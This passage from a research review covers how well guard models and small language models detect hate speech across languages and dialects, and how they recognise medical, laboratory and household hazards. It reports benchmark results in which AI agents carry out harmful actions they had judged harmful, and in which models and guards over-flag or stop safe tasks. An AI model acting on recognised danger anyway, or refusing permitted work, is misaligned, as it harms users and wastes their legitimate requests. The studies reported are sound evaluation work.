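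Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If two checks fail at rates a and b, and their failures have correlation ρ, the rate at which both fail is

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a) · b(1 − b))

With a = 0.20, b = 0.15 and a correlation of 0.3, about 7 of the 100 harmful requests get through, more than twice as many as with unrelated failures.

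Correlations of about that size may be typical. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models, with 1.7 to 405 billion weights, judge whether factual statements were true. The average correlation was 0.25 for the models' answers and 0.28 for classifiers on their activations. With one type of activation classifier, choosing two models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell by only about one point. With another type, it rose slightly. Using more accurate detectors helped more than using more varied ones. Correlations may differ for judgments of harm, because people disagree more about what is harmful than about what is true.

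*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* covers both Llama Guard 3 and a monitor that reads the answering model's own harm signal. The requests they catch are mostly ones the model would refuse anyway. If that holds for phone models, a guard adds much less protection than its recall suggests.

Two detectors trained on similar data would both miss any harm that the data leaves out. The Qwen team, for example, translated its examples into 15 more languages to make up for scarce data, but translation won't supply a local insult missing from the original. Detectors that learn from the same labels will also repeat the same labeling mistakes. Such overlap is common because developers reuse each other's work. The recipe for classifiers that run on ordinary processors uses Llama Guard 3 as its teacher and WildGuard's training examples as its text. Shared data can also produce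 shared false alarms, for instance if both detectors have learned to treat "kill" as a sign of danger.

Separately trained guards differ somewhat. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared the verdicts of three guards using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Llama Guard and WildGuard scored 0.66 with each other, and each scored just under 0.5 with Google's ShieldGemma. Each guard was also more sensitive to different kinds of harm. Some of that variety could help a developer who combines two guards, but some of it only reflects different rules about what to flag. Blocking whatever either guard flags would also block every harmless request that either one flags by mistake.

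## Do small models recognize slurs, dialect insults and implicit hate?

The same word can insult someone or express solidarity, depending on the community, whereas a request for bomb instructions means much the same everywhere. People used "queer" as a slur for decades, and many now proudly call themselves queer, so a model that has learned only that the word is dangerous will flag a Pride march invitation that contains it. The model has to work out who is speaking to whom to tell the two uses apart, and a single message often doesn't include that information.

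Many insults, such as "sinkie", are so rare in training text that a small model may never learn them, as experiments by Gu and colleagues suggest.

Implicit hate, which contains no slur, profanity or open insult, is even harder to recognize. An invented example is "Funny how things go missing whenever those people move in." Every word is harmless on its own, so no list of bad words would catch it.

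### Implicit hate in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested five systems on statements from HateCheck and its multilingual successor. Native-speaking experts wrote or checked the statements. Each of the eleven languages had about 140 implicitly hateful statements. The contrast cases were roughly 900 harmless statements that look hateful, such as posts that quote an insult to condemn it.

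Two of the systems were the Qwen3Guard models with 0.6 and 8 billion weights. A third was PolyGuard, a 7-billion-weight guard trained in 17 languages, including all eleven in the test. The others were a keyword list and a toxicity classifier. The table compares the two Qwen guards with individual native speakers who labeled the same statements. The speakers' score is balanced accuracy, which equals AUC for yes-or-no judgments.

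| Language | Harmless flagged: 0.6B | 8B | Implicit hate missed: 0.6B | 8B | AUC: 0.6B | 8B | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.3% | 26.2% | 15.0% | 8.6% | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Polish | 43.5% | 31.1% | 42.1% | 18.6% | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Average of nine languages | 44.9% | 27.7% | 26.7% | 13.6% | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Arabic | 43.4% | 28.7% | 49.7% | 63.4% | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
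| Hindi in Latin letters | 22.7% | 19.9% | 72.1% | 77.1% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

(The nine languages are English, Mandarin, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, German, Portuguese, French and Polish.)

The larger guard made fewer errors of both kinds in those nine languages. Its lead over the smaller one on standard English collections was only about one F1 point, so those collections evidently contain few cases this hard. The extra weights brought almost no improvement in Arabic and romanized Hindi. The larger guard missed more implicit hate than the smaller one because it flagged less content of every kind.

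A different cutoff would barely help the small guard. In English it flagged 85.0% of the implicit hate and 41.3% of the harmless statements, a selectivity of 44 points, and its AUC of 0.73 allows at most 46. In romanized Hindi its selectivity was 5 points out of a possible 8. Changing PolyGuard's cutoff could help a lot in English, where it missed only 0.7% of the implicit hate but flagged 60.7% of the harmless statements. Its selectivity there was 39 points, while its AUC of 0.87 would allow up to 74. A different cutoff would do little in Arabic and romanized Hindi, where PolyGuard's AUC was 0.59 and 0.54 even though it was trained in both languages.

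Much informal Hindi online is written in Latin letters, but the keyword list's Hindi entries were in the Devanagari script, so they matched nothing. The toxicity classifier did better than any of the guards, with an AUC of 0.64, so current methods can detect some harmful text in romanized Hindi. The Qwen guards over-flagged (marked harmless text as harmful) least often in romanized Hindi, so anyone who looked only at over-flagging would conclude that the guards treated Hindi speakers best.

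In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than the native speakers, by 6 to 55 points. The keyword list was close to guessing in every language. It caught implicit hate mainly through the names of groups, such as "gay" and "black", and the same names caused its false alarms. The small Qwen guard seems to have a milder form of this problem, since it flagged about 65% of the statements that condemned hate and 52% of the reclaimed slurs.

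The test has several weaknesses. The implicit-hate statements in each language come from only about 20 sentence templates, so 140 statements provide much less information than 140 independently written ones would. Developers built the guards to judge requests to a chatbot, so a hateful remark without a request is an unusual input for them. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so the systems may have seen parts of it in training, which would inflate their results. The English comparison is slightly unfair in the other direction, because the English suite kept only statements on which most annotators agreed.

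The three researchers also have a commercial interest in their argument that detectors should look at behavior instead of vocabulary, because they are all connected to Tuteliq, a company that develops tools for detecting harmful behavior in conversations. However, they tested none of the company's products, and they released the results for every case so others can check them.

### Southeast Asian and African languages

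None of those eleven languages is short of training text. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar suite for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, which includes a statement only if three native speakers agreed on its label. The researchers asked general chat models, instead of guards, whether each statement was hateful. The table gives F1 scores for two small Llama models and OpenAI's much larger o3. The Singlish column comes from an earlier suite for Singapore.

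| Model | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese | Singlish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3B | 67.4 | 62.8 | 72.2 | 74.4 | 69.5 |
| Llama, 8B | 65.1 | 59.5 | 69.1 | 72.4 | 73.9 |
| o3 | 89.0 | 82.6 | 80.2 | 87.6 | 83.1 |

The 3-billion-weight model did slightly better than the 8-billion-weight one in all four Southeast Asian languages. But about two thirds of the statements are hateful, so a single F1 score may not show how well a model classifies the harmless ones.

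Most models did well on threats, slurs and hateful profanity. They did worst on statements that quote or mention hate to condemn it, and poorly on negated hate, such as "I would never say that they're all thieves". Results on implicit hate were uneven. Ng and colleagues conclude that detecting explicit hate is largely solved under controlled conditions, but that models still struggle when the meaning depends on more than the words. The suite has no reclaimed slurs, so the Singlish statements don't test whether a model would accept a Singaporean's joke about "us sinkies".

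The researchers then trained the smaller models on up to 5,000 labeled social media posts per language. The 8-billion-weight Llama improved by 6 to 8 points in all four languages. The 3-billion-weight Llama gained 3 to 4 points in Tagalog and Vietnamese but lost 9 in Indonesian and 5 in Thai. Those losses may not be due to its smaller size, because on a second, more colloquial set of statements written by a language model, it improved in all four languages while the larger Llama got worse in two. Training also made several models worse at recognizing implicit hate in some languages, probably because the posts contained plenty of open abuse and few subtle cases.

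Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) collected posts from X in 15 African languages for *AfriHate*, and native speakers who knew the local culture labeled each post hateful, abusive or neutral. Models' performance depended heavily on the language. The researchers also point to documented cases in the Global South of both missing moderation and censorship based on keywords taken out of context.

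A detector for such languages can be small if it is trained on the right examples. *AfriGuard* (2026) describes a classifier with only 270 million weights, trained on English and African-language data, that was competitive with ShieldGemma and other much larger guard models at separating safe from unsafe text. The test covered safety in general, so it doesn't show how well the classifier detects implied insults.

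### Insults lost in translation

A developer without local examples might translate each message into English and check it there. In *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches*, Usman, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) tried translation on tweets in English, Spanish and Urdu. Google Translate turned one of the strongest Urdu obscenities and a strong Spanish one into "jerk", so a detector given only the English would lack the information needed to judge how hostile the original was.

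Models sometimes missed insults even when they read the original Urdu. Calling someone a dog or a donkey is an insult in the language, but Qwen2.5 72B labeled a sentence meaning "this guy is totally a dog" as neutral, and a small BERT classifier made the same mistake with "you are a donkey". The Qwen model is more than 20 times too large for a phone, so small size can't be the only reason for such mistakes. Qwen reached an F1 of 81 on the Urdu tweets, while a simple classifier that counts words reached 77. The gap may be narrow because Usman and colleagues found the tweets by searching for particular words, including insults.

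Training on local examples can greatly raise a model's test scores. *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (Zubair, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) used about 44,000 labeled comments in Urdu written in Latin letters. Adjusting only about 7 million weights raised the F1 of Gemma 2B from 21 to 91, close to the 94 that 7- and 8-billion-weight models reached after the same training. The starting score exaggerates the improvement, however. Before training, Gemma labeled 22% of the comments correctly, and calling every comment toxic would have been right 18% of the time, so Gemma was probably flagging nearly everything regardless of its ability in Urdu.

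The final score may be too high as well, because the test comments came from the same collection as the training comments. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Tisha, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect in BanglaBERT, a small classifier for Bangla. Its F1 fell from 91.4 on standard datasets to 75.3 on about 200 newly collected posts from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, and to 63.4 on the implicit hate among them. Emojis conveyed some of the hate, and deleting them before classification lowered the score from 75 to 63. The sample is small, but the drop is large and is what one would expect if the classifier had mostly learned which words go with the label.

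### African American English and other dialects

The best-documented dialect bias is against African American English, even though models know English better than any other language. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues showed that classifiers trained on popular hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive as other tweets. Part of the bias came from the people who labeled the data. Sabadin and colleagues recount that annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told it was probably in African American English.

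The problem persists beyond those datasets. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a small and widely used classifier, gave text in African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high on average as text in standard American English. Its average scores for "identity hate" were 8.8 times as high. These averages can mislead if the two sets of text differ in content.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) avoided that difficulty by pairing texts in the two varieties. They studied reward models, which score answers during training so that a chat model learns which ones people prefer. The reward models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on the African American texts, and they frequently scored those texts lower than their mainstream counterparts. A chat model trained with such scores could pick up the same bias, even if its training data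 contained no biased hate-speech labels.

A scarcity of dialect text in training data probably contributes too. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports, from a review of earlier work, that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, partly because filters for quality and toxicity remove it. If the filters remove harmless text, the model loses examples of ordinary speech in that dialect.

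Writing an openly harmful request in dialect doesn't always make a model's answer less safe. *SalamahBench* (2026) put the same harmful requests to Arabic models in Modern Standard Arabic and in five regional varieties. ALLaM gave slightly fewer unsafe answers in four of the regional varieties than in the standard language, and only 0.9 points more in Moroccan. Karnak was much less safe than ALLaM in all six, so the choice of model mattered more than the dialect for these requests.

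These studies cover classifiers, reward models and Arabic chat models. None measures how often a chat model small enough to run on a phone (1 to 4 billion parameters) refuses a harmless request because it is written in African American English.

### Reclaimed slurs

In 2021, HateCheck tested four hate-speech detectors, which correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless statements with reclaimed slurs but almost all of those with harmless swearing. Sabadin and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, which contains plenty of friendly swearing but few slurs used in solidarity.

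Newer guards still have trouble telling reclaimed slurs from hostile ones. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight current systems on 300 social media posts containing the n-word, the f-word (the anti-gay slur) or the b-word. WildGuard, with 7 billion weights, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every hostile one. Llama Guard 3 8B put most of the posts it flagged under "hate", whether or not the slur was reclaimed.

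Every system had low agreement with the majority of community annotators. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 for the three words combined. Agreement was highest for the b-word, which people outside the group also use casually, and lowest for the n-word, for which almost every system scored below zero. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so labeling every post as reclaimed would have been 59% accurate. Only two of OpenAI's systems were more accurate than that, and only after the researchers gave them definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

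The definitions helped Gemma 2 9B but made Llama 3.1 8B worse. ShieldGemma 9B seemed to benefit most from an added rule that reclaimed language is allowed, and its F1 for spotting reclaimed uses rose from 45 to 64. But its estimated probability of a violation also fell for hostile posts, by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones. Much of the gain therefore came from flagging fewer posts overall, which would expose some users to more abuse.

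The models don't account for all of this, because people in these communities disagree among themselves. The posts come from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, in which Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators to judge slurs aimed at their own groups. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. Asking the annotators to assume that the writer belonged to the group raised agreement on whether to report a post only from 0.15 to 0.18. Only 21 people completed the task, and Chance and colleagues don't claim that they represent their communities. Still, when agreement is this low, a majority vote doesn't reliably give the right answer, and a model that departs from it hasn't necessarily failed to recognize anything.

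Some of the missing information is about the speaker. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained a classifier to estimate from a tweet and its author's profile whether the author is LGBTQ+, then used what it had learned in a second classifier that looks for reclaimed slurs. A phone assistant might have far more information about its owner than a short profile contains. But it would have to infer the owner's sexuality to decide which words the owner may use, and many people would find that worse than an occasional false alarm.

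### Open requests and implied insults

The near-chance results in Arabic and romanized Hindi may not contradict Aziz and colleagues, who found that harm can still be read from models' activations in languages with far less training text. Aziz and colleagues compared openly harmful requests with everyday instructions, while Sabadin and colleagues compared implied insults with look-alikes. Sabadin and colleagues also took their scores from guard models' verdicts rather than from activations.

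Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested whether the choice of harmless prompts matters. They trained a classifier on Qwen2.5 7B's activations for English prompts, then applied it to translations in nine other languages. They ran the test once with openly harmful requests and everyday instructions, and once with XSTest, which pairs unsafe requests with similar-sounding safe ones. The paper once describes both halves of XSTest as safe, apparently by mistake. The table lists their AUCs next to those of Sabadin and colleagues.

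| Harmful cases | Harmless cases | Source of the score | Arabic | Hindi | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open requests | Everyday instructions | Activations, Qwen2.5 7B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Open requests | Look-alike requests | Activations, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Implicit hate | Look-alike statements | Verdicts, Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.59 | 0.54 (Latin letters) | Not tested |

Look-alikes alone lowered the AUC almost to chance in Amharic and to about 0.79 in Swahili and Telugu. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model with 8 billion weights, showed the same pattern. This weakens the claim that models recognize harm in low-resource languages and merely fail to act on it. Some of what looked like recognition in the earlier study was probably sensitivity to topic and phrasing.

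Poor translation doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English, the Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese versions matched the originals about equally well, yet the AUC dropped by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. Another possible cause is the way models split words into tokens. Qwen uses about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word, which could dilute the signal at the end of the prompt. But it uses roughly five in both Hindi and Amharic, and the AUC held up well in Hindi.

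The test may overstate recognition in the better-resourced languages, because it used translations of the same English prompts the classifier was trained on. If a French translation produces nearly the same activations as its English original, the classifier will label it correctly even if it can't recognize harm in new prompts. The low scores may also understate recognition, since a model may represent harm in Amharic along a somewhat different direction, which a classifier trained only on English would miss.

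Even so, look-alikes can't explain the Arabic results, where the AUC stayed at 0.96 for open harm but was only 0.59 for implied harm. The most likely explanation is that recognizing an implied insult requires cultural knowledge that recognizing an open request doesn't, and that the guards lacked this knowledge in Arabic. The difference between activations and verdicts might also matter, since a guard's verdict may use only part of the information in its activations. For Hindi, the change of script is another possible cause.

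### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could settle much of this by testing open harmful requests and implied insults on the same small models, such as Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Native speakers would write both kinds in each language, each with a harmless look-alike. English, Arabic, Swahili and Singlish would be good choices, along with Hindi in both scripts. Everyday instructions would be a second, easier set of harmless cases. Each insult and its look-alike would go into the same request, such as "Put this line in a welcome message for our new colleague", so that the model has something to refuse. The insults and look-alikes would have to be many separate sentences, not variations on 20 templates.

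The researchers would then take three measurements for every model and language:

- the AUC of classifiers trained on the model's activations, one using only other languages and one using separate examples in the language itself
- the AUC of the model's own answer when asked whether the text is harmful
- the selectivity of its refusals

A classifier that only counts words should run alongside these, to show how much of the result vocabulary could explain.

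If the model refuses the Arabic insults no more often than their look-alikes, the classifiers can help locate the failure. If the classifier trained on Arabic examples does no better than chance, the model probably doesn't recognize the insults, and a new cutoff won't help. If that classifier does well but the one trained on other languages does badly, the model encodes the information differently in Arabic, and a modest number of Arabic examples might be enough to use it. If both do well, the failure lies between recognition and refusal, as Aziz and colleagues argue, and adding the harmfulness direction to the activations should make the model refuse the insults more often than the look-alikes.

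## Do small models recognize dangers in laboratories, homes and health advice?

A user who asks about removing limescale from a toilet that already contains bleach means no harm, and a plain refusal would be little help. The safe response is to warn the user against adding an acidic descaler or, for an agent that acts on its own, to stop before mixing one with the bleach. Either response requires the model to notice the bleach, know that it reacts with acidic descalers, and connect these facts while working on the limescale problem.

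Tests of danger recognition also need safe cases, because users soon stop reading warnings from a model that warns about everything. Selectivity here is calculated from the number of cases a model flags as dangerous, rather than the number it refuses.

### Knowing who should avoid a drug

The clearest test of how knowledge varies with model size is in medicine. In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models which disease a drug treats and which condition makes it dangerous to take. The antibiotic ciprofloxacin, for example, can worsen muscle weakness in people with myasthenia gravis. Each question had five options, so guessing would score 20%.

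As models grew from 0.5 to 14 billion weights, their accuracy on questions about what drugs treat rose from 31.5% to 49.8%, but their accuracy on who should avoid those drugs stayed between 22.2% and 27.2%. So little improvement is surprising because larger models usually answer more questions about rare facts correctly, and the largest model here was 28 times the size of the smallest.

Rayeed and colleagues suspect that the warnings are too rare in ordinary text. Wikipedia's articles on 574 drugs mention 20.3% of the uses in a medical database but only 9.8% of the dangers, while US drug labels mention both about equally often. The researchers could not check what text Qwen2.5 was trained on, and scarcity probably isn't the whole explanation. Even when Wikipedia mentioned the fact, the largest model answered 84.2% of the questions about uses correctly but only 40.0% of those about dangers.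 Many of the dangers are also obscure. The full labels mention only 22.9% of them, so a model that had memorized every label might still miss many of them.

In a harder version of the test, the wrong options were closely related diseases, and the models could choose "not enough information" instead of guessing. The smallest Qwen2.5 model answered 71.4% of the questions about dangers wrongly. The one with 7 billion weights was right no more often, but it chose "not enough information" for half of them. OLMo-2, which is the same size, answered wrongly 64.0% of the time, so size alone doesn't produce this caution.

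Models of 7 or 8 billion weights did much better when they were given the relevant fact to read, so they can apparently use a warning about a drug when they have one. A passage that named the dangerous condition raised their accuracy by 14.2 points, slightly more than a passage that named a use. Replacing encyclopedia text and research abstracts with the drug's official label raised accuracy from 40.0% to 55.8% on dangers listed on the label and lowered it slightly on the rest.

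### Checking a prescription against the patient

Ibuprofen is fine for most healthy adults but dangerous for someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin, so a model has to check the drug against the patient. For *MedGuardBench*, Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude write 5,001 prescription cases, each with a patient profile that lists details such as allergies, kidney function and current medicines. The table shows how some of the models did on 729 of these cases before any special training.

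| Model | Unsafe prescriptions flagged | Safe prescriptions flagged | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 75.2% | 10.0% | 65.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.8% | 47.7% | 48.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 83.2% | 15.0% | 68.2 |
| MedGemma 4B (medical model) | 92.3% | 38.6% | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.2% | 64.5% | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.1% | 33.4% | 54.7 |
| ShieldGemma 2B (guard) | 89.1% | 56.4% | 32.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 8B (guard) | 97.4% | 80.3% | 17.1 |
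| WildGuard 7B (guard) | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.5 |

Qwen3 4B, which fits on a phone, did better than a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The guard models did badly. WildGuard flagged almost nothing, while Llama Guard 2 flagged four fifths of the safe prescriptions. Developers train guards to find malicious or offensive content, and a prescription that would hurt one particular patient is neither. A guard can't make up for gaps in the answering model's knowledge unless developers train it to detect this kind of danger.

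Even Qwen3 4B's 65 points probably overstate what it recognized. When Khosravi and colleagues removed the patient's profile or swapped in another patient's, the untrained models' verdicts barely changed. The models must therefore have been relying largely on other clues in the wording of the case instead of checking the drug against the patient.

Training corrected much of this. The researchers trained the models on explanations linking each risk to the line of the profile that causes it, then tested them on drugs that were not in the training data. ShieldGemma 2B's selectivity rose from 33 to 80 points. Qwen3 4B reached 74, and then 80 after it also learned to write its own check for each kind of risk before giving a verdict. Putting a ready-made check in the prompt did not reduce false alarms. After training, removing the profile made the results much worse, as expected if the models were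 using it. But medical students reviewed only about a tenth of the cases, and false alarms remained a problem when the researchers tested the trained models on real patients' records.

In other medical tests, larger models were not consistently safer. In *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (2026), Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B answered 300 queries slightly more safely than Llama 3.3 70B, by about 0.7 points on a 15-point scale. *RxSafeBench* (2025) tested models in simulated consultations involving drug interactions and unsuitable drugs. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, had the best average among open models, scoring 59.3% on unsuitable drugs and 38.1% on interactions.

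None of these four studies reports separate results for suicidal crisis, where connecting facts matters at least as much. Suppose a user mentions being laid off, then asks how to find a new home for a cat, and later asks how to write a will. Each message is ordinary, but together they might be a warning sign. Someone moving abroad could also send the same three messages. A test built from single messages with alarming words would miss the person at risk and could wrongly flag people like the Singaporeans who joke about the MRT track. Refusing to answer could also be harmful, since the person may need help.

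### Seeing the danger in a picture

A phone's camera can show a model a danger that the phone's owner hasn't noticed, but the model has to find the relevant facts in the image. Describing the same scene in text is one way to tell whether a model misread the image or didn't know about the danger.

*Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models spot hazardous scenes in 1,207 computer-generated pictures of laboratories, since staging real accidents would be unsafe. The pictures were based on written scenarios from *LabSafety Bench* (2024), an earlier test in which no model identified more than 70% of the hazards. A language model turned each scenario into a list of objects, their condition and their relationships, and an image generator drew the scene from the list. The table gives F1 scores for spotting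 hazardous scenes. The lists in this comparison leave out labels such as "flammable".

| Model | Picture only | List only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 0 | 54 | 11 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 68 | 93 | 87 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86 | 96 | 94 |

LLaVA-NeXT's jump from 0 to 54 is weak evidence that it knows about hazards but can't recognize them in pictures, because 37.4% of the scenes are hazardous and a model that flagged every scene would also score 54. Its score rose to 72 only when the list included the hazard labels, which supply part of the knowledge the test is supposed to measure. Adding the picture to the list lowered the score to between 10 and 12, with or without those labels, so the picture seems to have interfered with the model's use of the list.

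Qwen3-VL 8B provides better evidence. It scored 93 from the list, far above what flagging everything would achieve, so it could recognize many dangers from text that it missed in the pictures. Some of the gain probably arose because the researchers listed only the important objects, which left the model much less to pick out for itself.

Much smaller models, Qwen3.5 with 0.8 and 2 billion weights, caught only 20% and 22% of the hazardous scenes in a set of 256 test pictures, but they rarely raised a false alarm. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained them to write their own list of objects before judging the scene, and to concentrate on the relevant part of the picture. After this training, the two models caught 58% and 69%, still with few false alarms. On a small set of real photographs, the 2-billion-weight model went from catching 1 of 13 hazards to 7, and it flagged none of the 8 safe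 photographs.

*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in simulated kitchens with six kinds of hazard, such as an unattended stove or a phone in the sink. Eleven models had to identify the hazard, first from the image alone and then with an accurate text description of the scene. In a separate test, the models had to deal with the hazard during a household task.

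| Model | Identified from image | Identified with description | Dealt with during a task, with description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.0% | 29.8% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 11.2% | 31.2% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 31.6% | 45.0% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 35.1% | 57.2% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 39.5% | 60.8% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 92.5% | 60.1% |

The best open-weight model identified 39.5% of the hazards from the image and the best closed model 52.5%, although the researchers tested the closed model on only 100 examples. With the description, the open-weight model scored 21 points higher and the closed model 40 points higher. Within each of the three open series, larger models identified more hazards. Differences between series were sometimes as large as those between model sizes, and Qwen2.5-VL 7B identified more hazards from images (30.3%) than Gemma 3 27B.

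Trouble reading the image can't explain every miss. Even when given the description, Qwen3-VL 4B identified 94.0% of fire hazards but only 3.3% of trip hazards, and the 72-billion-weight model identified only 14.1% of trip hazards. The models either failed to recognize trip hazards as dangerous or left them out of their reports. Yet nearly all the models reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had placed none.

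Multiple-choice tests can hide such failures, because the model can infer from the question where to look. For *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) photographed real laboratory benches with a robot's cameras. On multiple-choice questions about the scenes, Qwen3-VL 4B scored 72.2% and the 32-billion-weight version 76.6%. When the models assessed the scenes more freely, the smaller one underestimated the danger in 72.9% of the high-risk cases and the larger one in 40.0%, compared with 5.5% for trained people. A version of the 4-billion-weight model that reasons before answering underestimated the danger in only 37.1%, so reasoning made up for the difference in size. However, this measure doesn't penalize a model for exaggerating danger.

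Some laboratory tests provide little evidence about small models. In *PolyReal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to analyze the risks in photographs of real polymer laboratories. OpenAI's o3 had the highest F1 score, 41. The smallest open model whose size they give has 32 billion weights and scored 23.

### Connecting the facts during a task

The last column of the kitchen table shows how much performance drops when a model has another task to do. Qwen3-VL 32B identified 57.2% of the hazards when asked but dealt with only 19.7% during a task, even though it had the same accurate description. It chose the expected next step 80.7% of the time when there was no hazard, so poor planning alone doesn't explain the gap. The scoring was strict because a model had to both choose one particular corrective action and state that it was removing a hazard.

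Torres-Fonseca and colleagues had a second copy of the model spot hazards and pass its findings to the copy doing the task. This raised the 32-billion-weight model's score from 19.7% to 32.5% and the 4-billion-weight model's from 9.2% to 20.1%. The 8-billion-weight model did not improve overall. It dealt with more cases of appliance misuse but far fewer fires.

In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) separated the possible causes more cleanly, using agents that operate a computer. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page lists the hot tub at 40 °C. Another records that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and has been advised to avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page is alarming by itself. The agent doesn't need to know much about pregnancy, because the limit is written down, but it has to compare the two temperatures before it confirms the booking.

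Each of the 600 tasks came in several versions. In one, the facts appeared only on separate pages. In another, the user also stated them in a single sentence, so an agent that stopped only in this version knew enough to recognize the danger but had not combined the facts from the pages. A safe version lowered the tub's temperature to 32 °C to identify agents that stop even when there is no danger.

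| Agent | Harmful action, facts on separate pages | Harmful action, user states the facts | Safe version completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 7B | 45.8% | 50.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, without reasoning | 75.6% | 22.0% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, with reasoning | 40.4% | 5.0% | 91.8% |
| All general open-weight and flagship models | 17.5–91.6% | 1.1–22.0% | 91.8–99.6% |
| Proprietary Claude and GPT models | 0.0–3.6% | 0.0% | 24.2–83.6% |

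(The fourth row includes Qwen3.8 27B along with DeepSeek, Kimi and other models that the researchers reached through their developers' services.)

Most of the harm from the general models disappeared once the user stated the facts, so missing knowledge explains little of it. The proprietary models caused almost no harm, partly because they did less. Claude Opus 5.5 took no harmful actions in either version, but it stopped in 20.9% of the safe tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol at low reasoning effort balanced safety and usefulness best. It took the harmful action in 3.6% of runs when the facts were on separate pages and completed 83.6% of the safe tasks.

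Agents also ignored explicit warnings, and where a warning appeared mattered much more than who gave it. Zhou and colleagues moved a warning from the user's instruction to an email that the agent had to read on the screen, without changing its wording. Two versions of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each tested with and without reasoning, then took the harmful action in 7.4% to 58.3% of runs, compared with 0.9% to 17.0% when the warning was in the instruction.

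The researchers also showed models the relevant pages and asked whether to proceed. With reasoning, the models answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful bookings and only 9% to 15% of the safe ones. Yet when they did the tasks themselves, they carried out 18% to 51% of the harmful bookings, including many they had recognized as harmful: they had answered "stop" to more than four fifths of the ones they carried out. Some models wrote down the conflict, such as a pacemaker and an MRI scan, and still confirmed the booking. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash almost never mentioned the crucial fact before causing harm. A general instruction to check the screen for dangers lowered its rate of harmful actions by about 22 percentage points, with or without reasoning, but the rate remained far higher than when the user stated the facts.

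UI-TARS, the only agent in the study with fewer than 9 billion weights, differed from the others in that stating the facts did not help it at all. Its 45.8% rate of harmful actions makes it look safer than it is, because it completed only 60.0% of even the safe tasks. If it could also finish about 60% of the harmful tasks, it went ahead with roughly three quarters of those. Its size may not be the reason, because OpenCUA, a 32-billion-weight agent also specialized in operating computers, still took the harmful action in 71.6% of runs after the user had stated the facts.

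Models controlling simulated robots show the same gap between judging and acting. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes LBJ-Bench, which tests instructions that sound harmless but are dangerous in the scene, such as "close the microwave" when a cat is in the way of the door. When asked directly, ten of the twelve general models rated more than 87% of the dangerous instructions as risky. Only two refused more than 70% of them while controlling the robot. GPT-6 Luna rated 95.6% as risky but caused harm in 63.4% of its attempts. The researchers asked for these judgments only on dangerous scenes, so SEAM, which also tested judgments of safe bookings, is stronger evidence of recognition.

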